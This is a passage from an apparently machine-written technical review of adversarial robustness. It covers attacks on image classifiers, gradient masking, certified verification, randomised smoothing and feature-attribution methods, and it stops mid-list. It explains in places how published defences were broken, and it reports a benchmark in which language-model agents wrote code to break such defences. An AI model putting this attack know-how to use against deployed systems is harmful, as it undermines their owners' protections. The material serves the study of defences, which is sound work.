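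To find out where the ceiling comes from, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 altered test images with which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. On average, the people's accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on these images than on the originals. If they classified the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4, tested in the same way, would reach 85.31%.

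Many of the altered images no longer fitted their labels. The researchers kept an image as valid if at least two of the four participants (three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most people made the same mistake as the network, for instance because the attack had produced a recognisable animal of another kind. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people.

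Most of the missing 26 points are the network's errors, but some are a fault of the test, because a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what a small picture shows. The human figures are rough because all three people were members of the research team and the attack targeted the network, not them. The match between 90.46% and the ceiling could therefore be partly luck.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

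Papers on robust networks rarely state how accurate an ordinary network would be on the same task. VanillaBench makes this comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table gives the gaps in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks, in percentage points. The middle column covers only robust networks for which the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture is known.

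| Test | All robust networks, compared with the best ordinary network | Compared with the same architecture | Ten most robust, compared with the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −12.0 | −7.9 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | −7.7 | −4.0 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −29.5 | −14.0 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −13.1 |

These averages come from VanillaBench's tables. Its figure captions list the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 64%, which contradicts both the tables and RobustBench.

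The middle column is the fairest measure of how much adversarial training reduces performance, but it includes only nine or ten networks for the ℓ2 and CIFAR-100 tests. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks had extra training data, so their ordinary counterparts might have done better with the same data.

### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, and constructed data for which they could prove it. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two kinds of input:

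- One strong value equals y with a probability of 95% and −y otherwise.
- Many faint values, say 10,000, each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.03·y and a standard deviation of 1.

A single faint value barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03·y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every faint value from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, and the same rule is then right 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong value is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

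The proof shows that no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. After the attack, an example with y = +1 and a correct strong value is identical to a clean example with y = −1 and a misleading strong value. Examples with a correct strong value make up 95% of the attacked data, while those with a misleading one make up 5% of the clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of the misleading clean examples, so it can be right on at most a fifth of the attacked examples that look like them. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. In general, if the strong value is correct with probability p and the clean error is e, robust accuracy is at most e·p/(1 − p).

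More data cannot help here, because the limit applies to every possible classifier. The usual reply is that photographs differ from the constructed data, in which an attack can make the two classes indistinguishable. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that CIFAR-10 images from different classes always differ by about 0.2 or more in at least one pixel value. Changing both images by up to 8/255 per value closes a gap of only 0.06. An accurate and robust classifier for these images can therefore exist, but it is difficult to learn from the available examples.

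The leaderboard partly supports this reply. Between 2018 and 2024, robust accuracy rose by 30 points, and the best network's clean accuracy rose from 7.6 points below that of RobustBench's ordinary network to 1.1 below. Much of the improvement came from extra images. A network that combines the outputs of an accurate classifier and a robust one reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. But Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images show that attacks within the budget can change an image enough that people assign it to another class, and no classifier can match both the original label and the new one. The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues proved is probably real for a minority of images, while most of the gap observed so far reflects limited data and training methods.

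### Defences that hide the gradient

Many published defences made networks harder to attack with gradients but did not remove the errors, an effect researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels, which lie 17 steps apart, before passing the image to the network. Very small changes to a pixel usually leave its rounded value the same, so the input gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent cannot start. But an attacker who knows which way to move each pixel can still shift nearly half of them by a whole level, because a change of eight steps takes a pixel to the next level in about 8 of 17 cases.

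The attacker finds these directions by rounding as usual when computing the output, but computing the gradient as if the rounding changed nothing. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven depended on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly, using this method and related ones. The fitted attack on MeanSparse uses the same substitution.

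Some cases on RobustBench are much worse than MeanSparse:

- A defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer scored 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% after more random restarts and a longer gradient-free search.
- One based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Attackers then computed changes on the robust network from which it had been built, and its accuracy fell to 64.20%.
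- Three published defences with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% have robust accuracies below 0.3%.

Signs of gradient masking include a gradient-free attack beating one that uses gradients, changes computed on another network beating changes computed on the target, and accuracy staying above zero even when the attack can make very large changes. Careful developers can still miss it, as they tend to test a defence with the attacks they built it to stop. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences, most of whose developers had tried to design attacks against their own method.

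Randomness creates a similar problem. Each gradient reflects only one random draw, so the attacker has to average over many. One popular defence adds noise to an image and has a generative model remove it, in the hope that this also removes the adversarial change. In *AUTO-ART*, a survey of evaluation methods, Talluri (2026) reports that Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that this defence fails once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples the randomness properly, even if the defender takes a majority vote over several runs.

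For these reasons RobustBench does not admit defences that use randomness or run an optimisation for each input. This rule excludes the randomised network in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The paper reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training, which would beat the record. The test used AutoAttack's version for randomised networks, which averages 20 draws per gradient. Given how similar defences have fared, the figure should be checked with an independent attack before anyone relies on it.

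### Automating the attack on a defence

Designing an attack to fit a particular defence takes an expert days or weeks, so researchers have tried to automate it. In a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, summarised by Talluri, language-model agents had to break defences by writing and running their own code. The agent that did best on defences written as exercises broke 75% of them, but only 13% of those in the original research code. An agent with a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences in research code. Research code is harder to work with because it depends on particular versions of many libraries. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so these rates probably understate what current agents can do.

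A faster approach screens networks without attacking them. In 2025, Song and colleagues proposed a score that measures how well a network separates the classes in its internal representation. They tested it only on convolutional networks. Talluri estimates that it is about 30 times faster than projected gradient descent. Such a score can help researchers choose which networks to test with attacks, but it cannot replace those tests.

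### Changes that the training left out

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. For example, suppose two linear classifiers both give an image a score of 1. Classifier A gets its score from one input value of 1 with a weight of 1, while classifier B adds up 100 values of 0.1, each with a weight of 0.1. Lowering every input value by 0.1 reduces A's score to 0.9 and B's to 0, so training against small changes across the whole image favors A. But A's score falls to 0 if its one value is set to 0, whereas the same change to one of B's values only reduces B's score to 0.99.

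If an attacker can change every value by 0.1, classifier A's score falls to 0.9 and classifier B's falls to 0. If the attacker can change only one value, but by 1, A's score falls to 0 and B's falls to 0.9. Training against small changes to every value therefore favours A, even though A is more vulnerable than B to a large change in one value.

In 2023, Sihui Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended networks with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Talluri reports that average robustness had improved in newer networks, but accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging of these attacks for each network. A robust accuracy therefore holds only for the norm and budget stated with it. The result does not predict accuracy in everyday use, because the strongest settings may have been severe.

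### Robust encoders in vision-language models

Training a whole vision-language model adversarially from scratch takes too much compute, so developers usually make only its image encoder robust. The simplest method is to fine-tune CLIP on adversarially perturbed images, keeping its output close to the original model's, and then swap it into a finished model such as LLaVA. Malik and colleagues compared these encoders with encoders trained adversarially on image-text pairs from the web, for which they retrained the rest of LLaVA. The table gives average accuracy on four visual question-answering datasets at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The strongest attack tries to steer the model away from several correct answers, then attacks again the images that the model still answers correctly.

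| Image encoder | Unaltered images | Single attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on attacked ImageNet photographs (FARE) | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially trained on web images and text | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the language part | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

A robust encoder therefore helps a great deal, but the best model still loses almost two fifths of its accuracy. The kind of training data matters too. An encoder trained adversarially only to name ImageNet classes reached 36.6% on unaltered images and 10.1% under the strongest attack. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* argues that class labels carry too little meaning for tasks such as describing a scene, and trains the encoder with full captions instead. In one example,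 LLaVA was given an altered photograph of a crane. It described a man on a lawn mower when using the original CLIP encoder, a giraffe when using FARE, and a crane lifting concrete when using the caption-trained encoder.

Adversarial training of the language part fails if the encoder is fragile. When Malik and colleagues tried it with the original CLIP as the encoder, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 54.5% to 36.5% and accuracy under the strongest attack stayed at zero. The attack has probably already replaced the image's content by the time the encoder's output reaches the language part, which then has to learn correct answers from wrong information.

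Malik and colleagues trained with changes of up to 4/255, so their results at 8/255 show some resistance to larger changes of the same kind. All the attacks were limited by the ℓ∞ norm, so the results don't show how well the models would resist patches or rotations. Random noise protected their otherwise undefended model and still helped when the attack averaged over noisy copies of each image, but they do not claim that it would withstand an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

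## Proving that no small change alters the output

A network can withstand every known attack and still have adversarial examples, because an attack tests only some of the possible inputs. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) therefore treats accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the accuracy that anyone could prove.

A proof has to cover every change within the budget at once. For an input x with the correct class y, it states:

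for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the score of y at x + δ is higher than the score of any other class

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which someone has proved that no small change alters the output. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) distinguish exact methods from conservative ones. Given enough time, an exact method always determines whether a harmful change exists. A conservative method either proves that none exists or gives no answer, and it may give no answer even when the network is safe.

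### Searching every case

Exact verification turns the question into a set of equations and inequalities and asks a solver for an input that satisfies them all:

1. Limit each input value to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε.
2. Write the weighted sums in each layer as linear equations.
3. Write each unit of the form max(0, z), called a ReLU, as two cases. Either z ≥ 0 and the output is z (the unit is active), or z ≤ 0 and the output is 0 (it is inactive).
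4. Require some wrong class to score at least as high as the correct one.

Any solution is an adversarial example. If no combination of cases has a solution, there is no adversarial example within the budget.

In a tiny invented network, the correct class leads by 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and an attacker can set x anywhere between −1 and 1. Each of the two ReLU units is either active or inactive, which gives four combinations. If only the first unit is active, the lead is 1.2 − x, and if only the second is active, it is 1.2 + x. Both are at least 0.2 for the allowed values of x. In the other two combinations, x must be 0, so the lead is 1.2. The lead never reaches zero, so the attacker cannot change the answer.

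A network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also lead to fast solutions for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

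Many networks are much easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, starts with values that may violate some of the constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only when these fixes are not enough, and it often leaves most units unsplit.

### Pushing ranges through the layers

Bound propagation avoids the separate cases by computing a range for every unit:

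1. Start with the range of each input value.
2. For each weighted sum, find the lowest possible result by taking the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. Reverse the choices to find the highest result.
3. Apply the ReLU to both ends of the range.
4. Repeat this up to the last layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the answer cannot change.

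This takes little more work than running the network twice, and the ranges always contain the true values. But they are often much too wide, because the method treats the inputs to each sum as if they could vary independently. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but if x is between 0 and 1, each term has a range from 0 to 1, so the method gives the difference a range from −1 to 1. In a deep network, this excess width grows from layer to layer until the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

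Better versions store the bounds as linear formulas in x instead of plain numbers. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is exactly x, so the two terms cancel. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2, which gives bounds of −0.5 and 0.5 on the difference. Splitting the range at x = 0 makes the bounds exact, since ReLU(x) is a straight line on each side.

Branch and bound repeatedly splits the inconclusive cases and recomputes the bounds. This makes a conservative method exact, though it can again need exponentially many splits. The program α,β-CROWN used branch and bound to win the 2026 verification competition. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

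*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks with 100 to 138 million parameters, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. In some of the questions about the largest network, an ImageNet classifier, only one pixel could change. The two vision transformers for which the whole image could change had at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and their accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was about 60%.

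### Networks built to be verified

Developers can make proofs easier by including the bounds in the training loss, so that training also narrows the ranges. This lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49% for a CIFAR-10 network trained this way at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

A faster verifier would hardly raise the certified accuracy. Given 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left only 1.34% of the test images undecided, and verifying all of them would bring the network's certified accuracy to only 36.83%. Verification time matters more for a wider network trained at 2/255, which had a certified accuracy of 60.28% and 14.33% of the images still undecided.

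Another approach limits how fast the output can change. Suppose the sign of a single score decides between two classes, and no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If the score is 0.5, no change to the input with an ℓ2 length below 0.5 can reverse the sign. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that computing such a certificate takes only one run of the network.

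For an ordinary network, this argument gives a tiny radius because the growth factors of the layers multiply. If each of twenty layers can double a distance, the combined limit on growth is a factor of about a million, even if no actual change grows nearly that much. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, therefore use weight matrices that only rotate or reflect their input, which keeps all distances the same. They trained such networks with up to two billion parameters.

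### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier around an existing network. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the network on many such copies, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the network gives the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the vote, where

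R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. In practice, researchers assume the worst case for the runner-up, p_B = 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the radius is about 1.16. A change of that length could alter one pixel value completely, but spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, it would change each by less than one brightness step.

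The proof looks for the network that would be easiest to fool among all those with the same p_A. That network has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change δ, and after the change it still gives the top class with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a change of length 1 lowers this probability from 99% to about 63%, and a change of length 1.16 lowers it to 50%, at which point the vote can change. The argument doesn't depend on the network's layers, so it works for networks of any size.

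Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and another 100,000 to count how often the network chose it. From this count they calculated a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, and used it in the formula. If the bound is one half or less, the method abstains.

For σ = 0.5, if 99,000 of 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit is about 0.989 and the radius about 1.15. If only 100 copies are tested and 99 agree, the limit drops to about 0.911 and the radius to 0.67. Even if all 100,000 agree, the radius cannot exceed about 1.9, because a sample can miss rare disagreement.

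Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so we would expect up to ten false certificates among 10,000 certified images. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical. The certificate also applies only to the ideal vote. An attacker who stays within the radius may still make the vote so close that a sampled version abstains.

In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1 made much larger certified radii possible but lowered clean accuracy from 67% to 44%. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Newer systems lose less accuracy because they remove the noise with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, before classifying the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses this design for ImageNet, with a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and 10,000 noisy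 copies per image.

### How much researchers can certify

The table lists some of the highest certified accuracies reported for different methods. Budgets under the ℓ2 norm are lengths, measured with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

| Images | Norm and budget | Certified accuracy | Method and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 66.04% | Bounds in the training loss, 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | about 40% | SortNet, 2022 |
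| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | 81.7% | LipNeXt, 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | 55.8% | LipNeXt, 2026 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | 41.2% | LipNeXt, 2026 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 71% | Smoothing with a diffusion model, 2022 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 22.4% | LipNeXt, 2026 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 54% | Smoothing with a diffusion model, 2022 |

SortNet, by Bohang Zhang and colleagues, limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, measured in the ℓ∞ norm. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still ranks it above the networks trained with bounds when perturbations can be as large as 8/255. The paper reports an average gain of only 0.37 points over the best earlier ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet, so progress in training with bounds has become slow.

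Only the 8/255 row uses the same budget as the attack results for adversarially trained networks. Certified accuracy in that row is about 40%, compared with 73.71% accuracy under the best known attack. The ImageNet record of 62.12% under attack is for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Changing every pixel value by that much produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, far larger than any radius in the table.

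On ImageNet, smoothing certifies far more images than LipNeXt, though its guarantee is only probabilistic. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) also found that smoothing with diffusion models had the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet among the methods it compared, but the paper's own method was 9 to 12 times faster.

### What a certificate leaves out

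A certificate covers only the changes that its norm and budget describe. A slight turn of the camera, for example, needs a separate proof. The competition included such questions about indoor photographs, but the camera movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre along one axis or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

Certified accuracy is also an average over a test set and can fall when the data change. A developer can compute a new certificate for each image that a system processes in use, but this shows only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. A network that labels every image "cat" can be certified for every input and every budget, even though it mislabels every dog. Stability can even be a fault if a change within the budget turns the picture into one of something else, because the label should then change.

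A proof about a network also does not cover the camera that supplies the image or the program that acts on the answer. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an input very close to the boundary can get different answers on different machines. Verification programs also have faults. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition produced at least one result that the organisers recorded as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result and the program in fourth place had 94. Ladner and colleagues suggest that verifiers should eventually have to produce proofs that separate software could check.

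### Small controllers with a precise specification

These limits matter less when a network is small and engineers can write down how it should behave. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes in five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and outputs one of five answers: "clear of conflict" or one of four kinds of turn.

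Katz and colleagues proved, for instance, that the networks always give "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never give it when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Such a proof covers every situation in a stated range of distances, angles and speeds, including those that no test set contains. It shows both that the answer is stable and that it is the required one.

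The original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition still used these networks, with 186 questions and a limit of 116 seconds for each. Verification has therefore become practical for controllers of this size, but the proofs still depend on accurate sensors and on a specification that covers every dangerous situation. They also apply only to single answers, not to the flight that results from a series of them.

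Other questions in the competition, covering nine control tasks, also included the equations of motion of the controlled system. Two to six numbers described each system, and the question was whether it would stay safe starting from any state within stated limits. Nobody can write a formula for all the images that show a pedestrian, so image classifiers lack such a specification, and their certificates cover only small regions around individual photographs.

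## Explaining one output by scoring its inputs

A certificate shows that small changes to an input cannot alter the output, but not which parts of the input were responsible for it. Attribution methods give every input value a score for its contribution to one output. The scores form a heat map for a photograph, or a ranked list of factors for a loan application. The output f(x) is usually the score or probability of a single class. Different methods define "contribution" differently, and they can disagree even on simple functions with one or two inputs.

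### Gradients at a point and along a path

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, taken here for the output instead of the loss:

φⱼ = ∂f/∂xⱼ

It measures how fast the output changes when input j changes by a tiny amount.

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. Its gradient at x = 2 is 0, which is correct for tiny changes, but it would be odd to conclude that x did not matter, since the output would be 0 if x were 0. Very confident networks behave similarly, because a probability close to 1 can hardly rise further.

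Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, compare the input with a baseline x′, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the total change in the input value:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The gradient of the example function is 1 from x = 0 to x = 1 and 0 from x = 1 to x = 2. The average gradient is 0.5 and x changes by 2, so the score is 1. The scores of all inputs always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

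Two common requirements allow only one set of scores for this function: the scores must be complete, and an input that never affects the output must score 0. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that, under these requirements, if a model uses only one input, that input must receive the whole difference f(x) − f(x′).

The difference still depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, the score at x = 2 would be 0, because the output is 1 at both x = 1 and x = 2. With a black baseline, xⱼ − x′ⱼ is 0 for every black pixel, so black pixels score 0 even if the network recognises an object by its dark colour.

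### LIME's local linear fit

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs only the network's outputs:

1. Make many altered copies of the input. For a photograph, a program divides the picture into patches and greys out a random selection of them in each copy.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Give each copy z a weight π(z), which is larger for copies closer to the original.
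4. Fit a linear formula b + w·z to the outputs by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − b − w·z)² + a penalty for complicated formulas

Each wⱼ is then the score of input j. For a photograph, z lists which patches are still visible.

The scores depend on how far the copies are from the original. For the function above at x = 2, all copies between 1.5 and 2.5 have an output of 1, so the fitted slope is 0. With five equally weighted copies at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and no penalty, the slope is 0.2.

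### Shapley values and joint effects

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, applies this rule to the inputs of a model. The inputs switch one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, and each input's score is the average change in the output when it switches, over all possible orders:

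φⱼ = Σ over sets S without j of [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

d is the number of inputs, S is the set of inputs that have already switched, and v(S) is the output at that stage. There are 1,024 such outputs to compute for 10 inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, so programs sample some of the sets or switch whole groups of pixels at once.

Suppose both inputs of f = x₁·x₂ change from 0 to 1. If x₁ changes first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the opposite order, x₁ gets all the credit. Shapley values average over the two orders, so each input gets one half. Integrated gradients also give one half each, whereas the plain gradient at (1, 1) gives each input a score of 1.

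A score of one half does not predict the effect of changing one input, because setting either input back to 0 removes the whole output. Shanklin and colleagues show how this could matter to a loan applicant. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to select the reasons a lender gives for refusing a loan. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4 only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

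The rule splits the joint effect of credit history and credit use into 2 and 2, so a letter with room for two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter. If the credit use figure was a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

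Scoring each factor by the effect of removing it alone does not always work. If either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty, removing just one changes nothing, so both would score 0.

### Two inputs that always agree

To compute v(S), a program needs values for the inputs that have not yet switched. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three options. The program can insert fixed reference values, average over values taken from other examples, or average only over values that fit the inputs already switched.

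When inputs are correlated, models that give the same outputs on the data can have different attributions. Suppose a bank's table contains an applicant's yearly income and twelve times the monthly income, so that x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ have the same output for every applicant. But with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the first model's attribution is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, while the second model's is 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

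Both attributions are correct, because each identifies the column its model uses. They do not show that yearly income matters for repayment while monthly income does not. No amount of this kind of data could distinguish the two models, and which one the bank gets may depend on chance during training.

If the program instead averages only over values consistent with the known inputs, knowing either income determines the other. Suppose the average income is 0 on the scale used. Knowing either column alone then raises the expected output from 0 to 1, so each column gets a Shapley value of one half in both models. These values reflect the information in the data, but they give half the credit to a column that the model ignores.

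### Randomising the weights

Nobody has a list of correct scores for a real network, so Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested a weaker requirement: a map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and compared the new maps with the originals.

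The plain gradient changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in pictures without a trained network.

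In the integrated gradients map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the scores changed so much that their rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the visible shape to the method's multiplication by the input, which reproduces part of the picture in the map, so judging such maps by eye is unreliable.

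In another test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, but guided backpropagation still marked plausible parts of the digits. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that some methods that failed these tests had performed very well on other measures.

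Passing the tests proves little, since a program that used the weights only as a seed for random scores would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier that produces its own heat maps, and reports that randomising the weights greatly changed the maps. This result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, though the paper takes it as a sign that they show which parts of the image the model uses.

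### Removing pixels and retraining

Another test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how much the network's accuracy falls. But a photograph with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data, which can itself cause errors. So in 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and trained new networks on them.

On ImageNet, replacing a random 90% of the pixels lowered accuracy only from about 77% to about 64%. A good attribution method should find pixels whose replacement lowers accuracy more than that. Many popular methods, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, did no better than random selection. Two methods that combine the attribution maps of many noisy copies of the image did better.

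The model f = x₁ from the income example shows a weakness of this test. A correct attribution gives all the credit to x₁. If a researcher deletes x₁ and retrains, the new model can use x₂ and lose no accuracy, so the correct attribution fails the test. Neighbouring pixels often carry similar information too. The test therefore measures which pixels hold information that the rest of the image lacks, and these may not be the pixels that the original network used.

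### Planting a shortcut

Researchers who plant a shortcut in the training data know part of what a correct explanation should show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its classifications, including errors on a wolf without snow and a husky in snow.

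Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. LIME's explanations then showed them the image patches that had most influenced its predictions. Afterwards, only 3 trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

Some signals are harder to see and name than snow. A 2022 study led by Julius Adebayo planted a range of signals in images and found that attribution methods were ineffective for users who did not know what to look for, especially when the signal was something like a blurred background. A heat map can mark the background, but it does not show whether the colour, the objects or the blur mattered. Some maps also highlighted the planted signal when the network did not use it.

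### Disagreement between methods and between tests

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues measured how well six attribution methods agreed. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same output was below 0.5 across four tasks, on a scale where 1 means they rank the inputs in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 people who used such methods at work, and 84% of them had encountered disagreement between methods.

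Two methods can disagree and both be correct. At x = 2 in the first example, the gradient of 0 correctly describes the effect of tiny changes, and the integrated gradient of 1 correctly describes the difference from the baseline. For a linear model, the methods agree once the gradient is multiplied by the distance from the baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that, under the usual requirements, the remaining differences are limited by how strongly the function curves.

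Measures of faithfulness also disagree, so a user can't simply pick the method with the best score. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four inputs and an output of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three attributions for this output. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the scores and the actual drops. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when the model keeps only the two highest-scoring inputs, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when the model loses those two.

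| Scores for the four inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution is the most faithful under each measure. The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any one input, but its two highest-scoring inputs alone give an output of only 1. The other two attributions greatly understate the effect of removing the first input, but their two highest-scoring inputs matter more together.

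Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in a common form and find that the measures differ in which altered inputs they compare, what result they count as good, and how they combine the results. The disagreement is therefore not a measurement error that a larger experiment would remove.

### Scores that add up can hide the direction of an effect

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. An applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a network reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods cannot reliably answer such questions. They make these assumptions:

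- The method is complete and linear. Here, linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.
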